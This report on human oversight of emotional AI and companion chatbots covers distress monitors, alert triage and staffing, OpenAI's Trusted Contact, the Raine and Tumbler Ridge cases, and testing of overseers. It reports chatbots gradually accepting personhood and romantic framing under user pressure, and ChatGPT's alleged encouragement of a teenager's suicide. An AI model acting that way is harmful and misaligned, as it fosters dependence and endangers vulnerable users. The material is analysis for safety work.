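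Safety training can stop a monitor from judging some harmful material. Akpinar and colleagues used GPT-5.4.2 to judge seven of their eight behaviours. They used a DeepSeek model for the eighth, helping users to violate someone's privacy, because GPT-5.4.2 did not reliably return judgements on it. Monitoring software should treat a missing answer as an alert, because treating it as "safe" could let the worst material through.

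### Danger spread over many messages

To reproduce the gradual build-up of dependence, Singh and colleagues simulated users who became slightly more attached each turn, for up to 12 turns, even when the chatbot discouraged them. Some of the eight chatbots tested held steady, and others gradually gave way. When the user applied every type of pressure at once, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it was like a person rose by about a third of a point per turn on a 0-to-3 scale. In a 36-turn trial, an xAI model ended up calling the user "my beloved". Real relationships with chatbots can last for months, so 12-turn tests probably understate the problem.

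A monitor that reads only the current conversation misses warning signs from the user's earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called the "safety summary", a short, factual note about earlier signs of danger. A specialised model writes the note, and ChatGPT uses it in later conversations only when it is relevant to a serious risk. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 83% or from 20% to 28%.

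Such notes can be wrong. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, lower than the 4.93 for relevance. A mistaken note about suicide could change how the chatbot treats someone who doesn't know the note exists. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, which reduces the damage. Letting users see and correct them would reduce it further, though a user hiding a plan could then delete the warning.

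A less intrusive option is to store a number instead of a note. Factories have long used a method called the cumulative sum to detect machines that drift slowly out of adjustment. Applied to a companion app, it might work like this, with a daily risk score between 0 and 1 and an alert when the total reaches 3:

new total = old total + today's score − 0.2, but never below zero

A single bad day with a score of 0.9 adds 0.7 to the total, and seven days at 0.1 bring it back to zero. A daily score of 0.3 looks harmless, but it adds 0.1 each day and sets off the alert after 30 days. The company would have to tune these numbers on real data and keep a record tied to each user for weeks. That record is sensitive even without the conversations behind it, because it tracks the user's emotional dependence. The method fails if the user spreads the relationship over several apps.

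### A watchdog for the voice companion

Monitoring results must arrive before the bedside companion's next reply, so a fast classifier should check every message, and a model from a different developer should read the whole conversation whenever the classifier flags one. Both can work from the transcript alone, which misses cues such as a trembling voice but avoids further biometric inference. Another classifier can check the companion's replies in the background and add to the cumulative score. Staff can review the totals by language and app version every week.

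The company must also know when the monitor has failed, because an hour without alerts can mean either that nobody is in danger or that the monitor has crashed. The company can send a test crisis message through the monitor every few minutes and switch the companion to restricted mode if no alert follows.

The thresholds depend on what an alert triggers. If 0.15% of the 100,000 daily conversations involve a user in danger, a watchdog with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity produces about 1,130 alerts a day. If each takes half an hour to handle, 24 counsellors must be on duty at all times. At 99.9% specificity, there would be about 235 alerts, which would require five. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparable filter, in which trained reviewers check each automated alert before the company notifies a friend or relative the user has chosen. The voice companion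 can use a lower threshold if it offers flagged users a counsellor and connects only those who accept.

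## Turning an alert into a human decision

An alert from a watchdog system protects people only once someone decides what to do about it. Before the first alert arrives, a company needs a procedure for sorting alerts, informing the reviewer, choosing an action, recording it and following up.

### Sorting alerts by urgency

If reviewers read alerts in order of arrival, someone planning suicide tonight could wait behind a hundred alerts triggered by song lyrics. Sorting by the monitor's confidence is only slightly better. "I've thought about suicide for years" might score 0.95 and "goodbye, and thank you for everything" only 0.4, though the second message may need a faster answer. The order should depend on how likely harm is, how soon it could happen, and how severe it would be.

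| Level | What the alert suggests | First human look |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | An intention to act today, or an attempt already under way | 5 minutes |
| Urgent | Suicidal thoughts that seem to be getting worse | 1 hour |
| Routine | Distress without any sign of intention | 24 hours |
| Sample only | Fiction, homework or lyrics, according to a second model | A weekly sample |

The time limits are proposals for a trial. Software has to do most of the sorting, because a person who read every alert to sort it would already have done the review. If the software wrongly places an alert in the bottom level, distress can be missed, so a person has to read a sample of the alerts there.

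Alerts about the same user should also form a single case. Twenty alerts about one person in a week may look like twenty small problems if each goes to a different reviewer.

### What happens when half the reviewers are missing

The monitor in the earlier example produces 11,335 alerts a week for a million users. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes about 1,134 hours, so the company needs 38 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews.

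If it hires only 19, they can read 5,700 alerts a week, and the other 5,635 go into a queue. The table shows how the queue grows if reviewers take the oldest alert first. About 12% of the alerts concern people who are in danger.

| After | Unread alerts | People in danger among them | Wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5,635 | About 670 | 7 days |
| 2 weeks | 11,270 | About 1,340 | 14 days |
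| 4 weeks | 22,540 | About 2,680 | 28 days |

Sorting the queue is better than clearing it by cutting each review to three minutes, because reviewers with so little time would mostly read labels instead of conversations. If sorting put 80% of the true alerts in the half that gets read, 1,080 people in danger would receive a prompt review each week and 270 would not.

Even 38 reviewers have almost no spare capacity. Spread evenly over the week, they put about seven people on duty at any time, who can read 70 alerts an hour while 67 or 68 arrive. If arrivals double for one hour, the reviewers fall 65 alerts behind and need about a day at the normal rate to catch up. With ten people on duty, they would catch up in little more than an hour, but that takes 56 reviewers. A company that promises a fast response therefore has to pay some reviewers to be idle part of the time.

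### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer who sees only the flagged message can't tell a threat from a quotation. The reviewer's screen should also show the messages around it, the chatbot's replies, any earlier alerts about the same user, the user's age if the company knows it, and any help the user has already accepted or refused. It should also show whether the conversation is still going on, because that determines whether the reviewer can just ask the user.

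Reviewers usually don't need the whole chat history. A sensible default is to show them the current conversation and a dated list of earlier alerts, and to let them open older conversations after recording a reason. This protects the user's privacy and saves time, since a reviewer can't read months of messages in six minutes.

More context will not settle every case, because a company sees little beyond what a user types into its product. It may not know that the user has just lost a job, or that their sister is sitting in the next room. Reviewers should therefore choose the action that makes sense given this uncertainty, keeping in mind that waiting for certainty also has consequences.

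### Choosing an action and a recipient

Each possible action has its own threshold, because a mistaken phone number on a screen does far less harm than a mistaken police visit.

| Action | What others learn | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis number | Nothing | Slight annoyance |
| Offer a counsellor | The counsellor sees the conversation if the user accepts | An interruption |
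| Message a contact the user chose | That the user may need support | Embarrassment, and perhaps a strained friendship |
| Tell a relative the user did not choose | The same, but the relative may be hostile | Exposure, punishment or violence at home |
| Call the emergency services | Name, location and the reason for concern | A frightening visit, and possibly detention |

The recipient of an alert should learn only what they need to act. A friend calling the user needs to know that something is wrong, but not what the user wrote about their marriage. An ambulance crew needs an address and a description of the danger. China's rules partly settle who is contacted by requiring providers to reach a guardian or emergency contact in the most serious cases.

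A single reviewer should be able to take any of the first three actions. Before calling the emergency services, the reviewer should seek a second opinion, but should be able to go ahead if nobody answers within a set time. Requiring a second person to agree before an alert is closed, as on the hospital ward, would nearly double the review work here, so a large service should require this only for the most urgent alerts.

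### Trusted Contact, step by step

Trusted Contact, the feature that OpenAI began to introduce in ChatGPT in May 2026, shows how a company can put these choices together. It is optional and works as follows:

1. Consent: an adult user nominates one other adult. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.
2. Detection: automated monitors look for talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern.
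3. Notice: ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Review: a small team of specially trained people examines the situation.
5. Message: if the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notification by email, text message or in the app.

The message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes a request for the contact to check in. It contains no quotations or transcripts but links to expert advice on having such a conversation.

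The third step is probably the best part of the design because it avoids a secret report and gives users a chance to tell a friend in their own words. But users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who receives the notice could do so before the review ends, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens then. Removal should probably take effect at once, because the contact may be part of the danger, but a reviewer should treat it as a reason to offer the user a counsellor.

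OpenAI aims to review these alerts in under an hour but does not say how often it succeeds. An hour is quick for someone whose mood has worsened over several weeks but too slow for someone in immediate danger, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis services and says ChatGPT will still direct users to hotlines and emergency services when appropriate. It also warns that a notification may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

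The feature can't help people who have nobody to nominate or who never sign up. OpenAI cites general evidence that social connection protects against suicide, but gives no results from the feature itself.

Consent also keeps the workload manageable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the hypothetical monitor screened all of them and a person reviewed every alert, OpenAI would need about 34,000 reviewers. A small team could cope only if far fewer users were enrolled or the threshold for an alert were much higher.

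### Recording the decision and following it up

For each case, the record should show when the alert arrived, when someone first read it, what they decided and why. It should include decisions to do nothing, since a company will most need to examine those if somebody is later hurt. It should also name one person responsible for the case until it closes.

Notifying a user's contact doesn't resolve the alert. The procedure OpenAI describes ends with the notification, but the contact may have changed their phone number, or may read the message and fail to act. A company should ask the contact to confirm receipt and decide beforehand what to do if no answer comes within, say, 30 minutes. The next day, someone can ask the user whether the contact helped. Not everyone will answer truthfully, but the company would at least learn of contacts who made things worse.

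Follow-up also has to continue if the user leaves. A company that bans someone can no longer monitor them, and a user who opens a new account may start with no history of alerts.

### The Raine lawsuit: alerts without effective intervention

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot fostered psychological dependence and encouraged his suicide (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

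The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC wrote, includes an unusually detailed account of what the monitors detected. By that account, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day with it. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company had software that could do so and used it to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

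In a court filing that November, OpenAI argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The company added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

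The 377 alerts and the 100 referrals could both be accurate. Together they would describe a system that recognised danger many times and kept giving much the same response. If a user has seen a crisis number 50 times and the alerts are becoming more frequent, showing it again is unlikely to be enough. A procedure should therefore move a case to a human after a set number of alerts or a clear rise, even if no single message crosses the threshold. (In the count of crisis referrals that California will require, 100 referrals to one person could look like diligence.)

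Detection may have failed too. The family says the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. That strengthens the case for combining alerts over time, since a reviewer who already knew his history would not have depended on that one score. It is uncertain whether human review would have saved him.

No court has decided who is right. A California court has coordinated the Raine case with similar lawsuits. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of cases to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT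 is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would put it outside the stricter product liability rules.

### Tumbler Ridge: the threshold for telling the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The police identified an 18-year-old, who died at the scene, as the suspect. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting without telling the police.

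The software was meant to detect violent activity rather than emotional distress, so this is indirect evidence for emotional AI. But anyone who reviews a distress alert faces the same kind of decision.

The user had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. Automated monitoring detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it because it judged that the messages did not meet the company's requirement of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

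The alert did not reach the police because of the threshold for action and because the employees who were worried about the account could not refer it themselves. A more sensitive monitor or more reviewers would not have changed the decision, since those employees were already aware of the account.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision and the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. The main change is that reviewers no longer need to find a target, means and timing in the chat for a case to meet the threshold for police referral, because a user may be dangerous without discussing all three. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under the new rules.

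OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, crisis resources suited to the user's location, periodic checks of its automated thresholds, and better detection of banned users who return. The last promise responds to OpenAI's failure to discover the suspect's second account until after the police had released the suspect's name.

Suppose reviewers think there is a 1% chance that a user will attack someone. Few people would call that a credible and imminent risk. But if missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral should be about 0.1%, and this user should be referred. Of every 100 users referred at a 1% risk, however, 99 would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next, since a quiet check of existing records harms an innocent user much less than an armed visit.

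The police may also be able to combine warnings when no single company sees them all. The Decoder mentions that the suspect had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but OpenAI's statement that it would now make the call does not establish how the police would have responded. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders can't judge how reasonable the original decision was.

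### Earlier notification or more privacy

The timing in both OpenAI cases is an argument for earlier notification. The alerts came months before the deaths, when a parent, a doctor or the police might still have had several ways to help. A chatbot can't sit with someone overnight or take them to a clinic. Waiting for an explicit plan also risks the kind of late takeover that went badly at Alibaba, although customer service is only a loose comparison.

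The objections to China's rules also support the case for privacy. Users who expect to be reported may stop mentioning suicide, and the report may reach someone hostile. Most alerts are false, so if a company used a low threshold for reporting, most of the people it reported would not be in danger.

How much silence would cancel the benefit? Suppose a chatbot's own response helps 10% of the people in danger who confide in it, and notifying somebody raises this to 15%. If a share s of them stop confiding because of the notifications, the policy helps more people as long as:

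15% × (1 − s) > 10%

This holds until a third of them fall silent. If notification raised the benefit only to 11%, fewer than one in ten falling silent would cancel the gain. The calculation leaves out harm to people the company reports by mistake, which would lower the limit further. Nobody seems to have measured either number for chatbots, so confident claims on either side are guesses.

For now, whom a company contacts after an alert should depend on who is in danger. When adults may harm only themselves, the company should give a lot of weight to their own choice of contact and go beyond it only if the danger seems immediate. When a user may harm others, the threshold for telling the police should be lower, because the possible victims haven't agreed to anything. For minors, notifying a parent is a reasonable default, but a reviewer needs the power to choose someone else if the conversation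 suggests that home is unsafe.

Whatever rule a company adopts, users should learn it when they sign up, in a sentence or two they will remember. People who know that a friend may receive a short message that doesn't quote them can decide what to confide. If they believe the conversation is completely private and discover otherwise during a crisis, they have good reason not to trust the next offer of help.

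## Testing whether the oversight works

A company can appoint an overseer, install a stop button and write a procedure for alerts without preventing any harm, so someone has to test whether these measures work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A company should decide which of these it claims to provide, because a drill can show that a handover works but not that anyone notices wrong labels.

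### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. It is a short position paper that offers arguments but no data.

An auditor can use a checklist based on Article 14, which covers items such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles ordinary product safety audits. But an overseer who has heard of automation bias and still accepts nearly every label would pass. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often the audit should be repeated.

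In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while someone measures whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. A company can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining an output. These tests provide evidence of how well the oversight works and show what to improve. But they are expensive and need people who know how to run studies with human participants. A result from a hospital may not hold in a call centre, and a software update or a change of staff can make the result out of date.

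Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient, because oversight that doesn't work can also get a clear pass. It would be better to use checklists for facts an auditor can verify by looking, such as whether the rota names a deputy, and tests for anything that depends on what people notice or do.

They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could later defend it as the best possible. Defining failure in writing before the test begins is a good protection against this.

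### Seeded errors in ordinary work

A seeded error is an output that the tester knows to be wrong and slips into the overseer's normal work. A test could run as follows:

1. Collect past cases in which the software was wrong and the observed person said what they had felt. Invented cases tend to be too obvious.
2. Add past cases in which the software was right. Otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
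3. Mix both into the queue at unpredictable times, with the usual screen and time limit.
4. Intercept the overseer's decision, so that no customer gets a call and no real record changes.
5. Tell the overseer afterwards which cases were tests and what the right answers were.

Overseers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. If managers use the scores to set pay, overseers will put their effort into recognising tests.

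Overseers miss errors for different reasons, which need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a meaningful cue from noise, and ask whether the overseer had the right information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly. More training might help an overseer who heard the caller mention a stammer and still accepted the label "angry", but it won't help one whose screen never offered the recording.

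Too many seeded errors can make an overseer seem more reliable than they are, because someone who sees a wrong label every ten minutes is presumably more alert than someone who sees one a week. The share of errors in the test should therefore be close to the real share, which makes testing slow. At two seeded errors a day, a hospital ward needs a month to test the overseer on 60 errors.

### Outcomes with and without the overseer

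Catching an error reduces harm only if the person affected then has a better outcome. The most direct test is for the company to randomly assign cases to the AI alone, the AI with an overseer, or a person without the AI, and compare outcomes such as how long distressed patients waited for help. The group without AI is needed to show whether the AI and overseer together do better than either would alone. If a hospital's nurses do equally well without the AI, the hospital could stop using it.

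Leaving distressed patients to unsupervised software to test the oversight would be unethical. For serious harms, the company can instead record what the software would have done by itself and compare that with what the overseer did, although it then has to estimate what would have happened to the patient. Randomisation is easier to justify where mistakes are mild. For example, a call centre can choose at random which calls the overseer reviews, while the overseer keeps the power to stop the whole system.

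Testing whether review reduces a rare harm requires a large sample. If a harm affects 2% of cases without review and 1% with it, the company needs about 2,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Timed stop drills

A stop drill checks whether people and equipment meet the time limits in the specification, such as the 15 minutes proposed for suspending a harmful version of the voice companion. The tester stages a fictitious incident without warning and records when someone noticed it, decided to stop the system, and pressed the button, and when the system reached a safe state. Recording each time separately shows where any delay occurred. In a stop that took 40 minutes, for example, staff might have spent 38 minutes looking for someone with the authority to shut the system down and two minutes doing it.

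The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers the target, criteria, process, effects and side effects of moving an AI system from one state to another. Side effects are the easiest to overlook, so after each drill the tester should check whether the microphone is really off, whether staff can still see old emotion labels, and whether the user can still reach a person.

Some drills should take place at night with the usual manager unreachable. Thirty successful drills in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and few companies will hold hundreds. Software can test the link between the stop button and the microphone thousands of times, so the drills can focus on what people do.

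### Simulated distress conversations

For a companion app, the company also has to test every step from a user's message to a human response. A clinician or trained actor plays a distressed user on an account that looks ordinary to the reviewers. The scripts should include people who deny their distress or get worse over several weeks, as well as users who only seem distressed, such as a songwriter quoting lyrics.

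Before the test, clinicians mark the point in each script at which a human should step in. The tester then records how long after that point the alert came, when a person first read it, and whether the response suited the danger. Language models can play far more users than actors can, but they may express distress in ways that other models can easily detect, so their results need checking against conversations played by people.

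No real user should wait longer because of a test. The software should withdraw a simulated alert when a queue forms, and the company should bring in extra staff if it wants to test a busy night. During a test, messages meant for friends or the police must go to a dummy contact.

### Reviewing what the software left alone

Random sampling of unflagged cases finds very few crises, so a company that wants to estimate how many it misses should sample more heavily from cases just below the cut-off, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

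Suppose an app leaves 20,000 conversations unflagged in a week, each with a different user, and 2,000 of them scored just below the cut-off. Reviewers read 400 of these 2,000 and find eight people in danger, which suggests 40 in the whole group. They read 600 of the other 18,000 and find one, which suggests another 30. The app therefore missed an estimated 70 people. Applying the combined rate of nine in 1,000 to all 20,000 conversations would give 180, which is too high because reviewers read a larger share of the conversations near the cut-off. If the app correctly flagged 130 people that week, its sensitivity was about 65%.

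This estimate is rough because much of it depends on one case. If reviewers had found no cases among the 600, the total would be 40, and if they had found two, it would be 100. Reviewers, like overseers in their daily work, should not know which conversations the software flagged. Anyone they find in danger should get the same help as after a real alert.

### When people dispute the emotion

Testing a label means comparing it with a reference answer, but emotions often don't have an agreed one. Langer and colleagues give the example of fatigue, which could be a physical effect of too little sleep or a symptom of depression. Testers can make progress by choosing a question that somebody can answer.

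| Question | Best available answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How did the person come across? | The judgements of several independent observers | May say little about what the person felt |
| What did the person feel? | The person's own account soon afterwards, with "mixed" and "don't know" as options | People forget, or hide what they felt |
| Did the person need help? | The assessment of a clinician who spoke to them, and later events | Any help they received affects those events |

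The question about help is usually the most useful for safety, because the overseer has to decide what to do and can do that without settling whether a patient was frightened or angry. When observers disagree, the tester should record how they split instead of using the majority answer, and should report the results with and without the disputed cases.

Some seeded errors don't depend on what anyone felt, such as a label attached to the wrong patient's file or derived from a silent recording. An overseer who misses these is not checking properly. Catching them shows that the overseer is paying attention, but not that they can judge harder cases.

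### An overseer who adds errors

Suppose a hospital ward tests an overseer on 600 outputs from its distress detector, each about a different patient, and 60 of the outputs are wrong. The overseer catches 33 of these, or 55%. With so few errors, chance has a large effect, and the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 67%. The overseer also wrongly overrides 54 of the 540 correct outputs, or 10%. If every override reverses the output, the number of errors afterwards is:

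60 − 33 + 54 = 81

The overseer catches more than half of the errors and still leaves the ward with 35% more of them. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a low rate of wrongful overrides does a lot of damage. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > wrongful override rate × share that are correct

With rates of 55% and 10%, this holds only if more than about 15% of the outputs are wrong. The same overseer could therefore improve a poor detector's results but worsen a good one's.

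The calculation also depends on the reference answers. Suppose 12 of the 60 outputs marked wrong were actually correct, and the overseer had rejected nine of them. Then the overseer caught only 24 of 48 real errors and overrode 63 correct outputs, so errors rose from 48 to 87.

### Weighting errors by severity

A simple count gives a needless visit to a calm patient the same weight as leaving a distressed patient alone. The overseer in the example may still be worth having if correcting a wrong output prevents, on average, more than about 1.6 times (54 ÷ 33) as much harm as a wrongful override causes.

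The average doesn't show which mistakes the overseer makes. Suppose 100 of the 600 patients were distressed, and the detector missed 20 of them and raised 40 false alarms. Anna and Ben, two hypothetical overseers, each correct 14 of the 20 misses and 19 of the 40 false alarms. Each also makes 54 wrongful overrides. Anna dismisses eight true alerts and sends nurses to 46 calm patients whom the detector had correctly not flagged, while Ben dismisses 20 true alerts and sends nurses to 34 such patients.

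| | No overseer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed patients left alone | 20 | 14 | 26 |
| Needless visits | 40 | 67 | 55 |
| Total errors | 60 | 81 | 81 |
| Weighted harm, if leaving a distressed patient alone counts as ten needless visits | 240 | 207 | 315 |

Anna's oversight prevents six distressed patients from being left alone but causes 27 more needless visits. It is worth having if leaving a distressed patient alone is more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless visit. Ben has the same catch rate and override rate as Anna, but he makes both kinds of error more common, so his oversight isn't worth having however the two errors are weighted.

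Anna caught 14 of 20 patients whose distress had been missed, but her true catch rate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. If she normally caught only 10 of 20, the weighted harm would be 247, slightly more than with no overseer. The ward should test her on more cases of missed distress before relying on her results.

It could also change her powers. If Anna could send a nurse but not cancel an alert, she would leave only six distressed patients without a visit and cause 86 needless visits. Her total of 92 errors would be the highest so far, but their weighted harm would be only 146. Ben's weighted harm would fall to 134 under the same limit. This supports the role sheet's rule that nobody may decide alone to close an alert without a visit. The rule would be a bad one if needless visits took nurses away from patients in greater need, so clinicians and patients should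 agree on the weights before the test.

### What to measure, and when to suspend the system

Performance can change after a successful launch, so the company has to keep measuring. The limits below are proposals, and each company should set its own before seeing any results.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Result that should suspend the system |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded errors, pooled over several months | Even the top of the 95% interval is below the agreed minimum |
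| Wrongful overrides | Seeded correct outputs | Weighted harm is higher with the overseer than without in two tests in a row |
| Time to halt | Drills and real stops | Sensing or inference continues after any stop |
| Differences between groups | All tests, split by language, age, disability and other relevant traits | One group suffers clearly more serious errors, beyond what chance would explain |
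| Reviewer drift | The same old cases, shown again every few months | Performance stays below the minimum after retraining |

Small samples are a particular problem when comparing groups. If overseers catch 18 of 30 errors about patients who are native speakers and 12 of 30 about other patients, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 45. The gap could be due to chance, or it could be very large. The company should collect more cases quickly instead of reporting that it found no significant difference.

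Drift in an overseer's judgement is hard to see in everyday figures, because the overseer may reject fewer of the software's labels out of fatigue or because the software has improved. Having the overseer repeatedly judge a fixed set of old cases without seeing the software's labels helps to separate these explanations, because better software cannot change those judgements. The set should be large enough that nobody remembers the answers.

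The company should repeat the failed test before restarting a suspended system. If the overseer's working conditions caused the failure, replacing the overseer will not fix the problem.

Besides its usual record of each decision, the company needs to record the software version and cut-off, what the overseer saw, the overseer's first impression, and what happened to the person. It should keep dated copies of the test plan and pass marks, and keep the list of seeded cases hidden from overseers. It can delete most of the recordings once the checks are complete, to limit how much intimate material it keeps.

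### The state of the standards

Europe does not yet have an official test that a company can pass. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet a requirement if it conforms to the relevant harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management.

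The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate standard for human oversight, EN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC had promised the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). That date looks optimistic, given that comments on this draft closed only in October.

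The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists clauses on reaction times, overload, cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible, disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and moving to a safe state. The draft also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness. If the final version keeps the clause on testing, a checklist item about training will probably no longer be enough.

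According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, the draft standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. Companies that use emotional AI will therefore probably still have to decide for themselves what counts as a wrong emotion label.

ISO/IEC 42105 is the international counterpart. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as an extension of TS 8200 that gives guidance to all types of organisations throughout an AI system's life cycle. A 12-week ballot on the draft began in November 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July 2026, along with standards on logging, testing AI and reporting incidents.

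The engineering association IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* in 2024. Known as IEEE 7014, it covers the development, deployment and decommissioning of emotional AI and is free to read. It applies to systems that identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, according to the IEEE working group. That includes text-only companions, which the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes.

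In February 2026, IEEE (2026) approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or other partners. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, the extension contains 29 recommendations, on subjects including dependency, sycophancy, children and crises, and developers following it should back their claims with evidence. The lab recommends it to regulators and courts as a benchmark of good practice, but the lab is not neutral, because its member Andrew McStay chaired the working group. Following either IEEE document does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.
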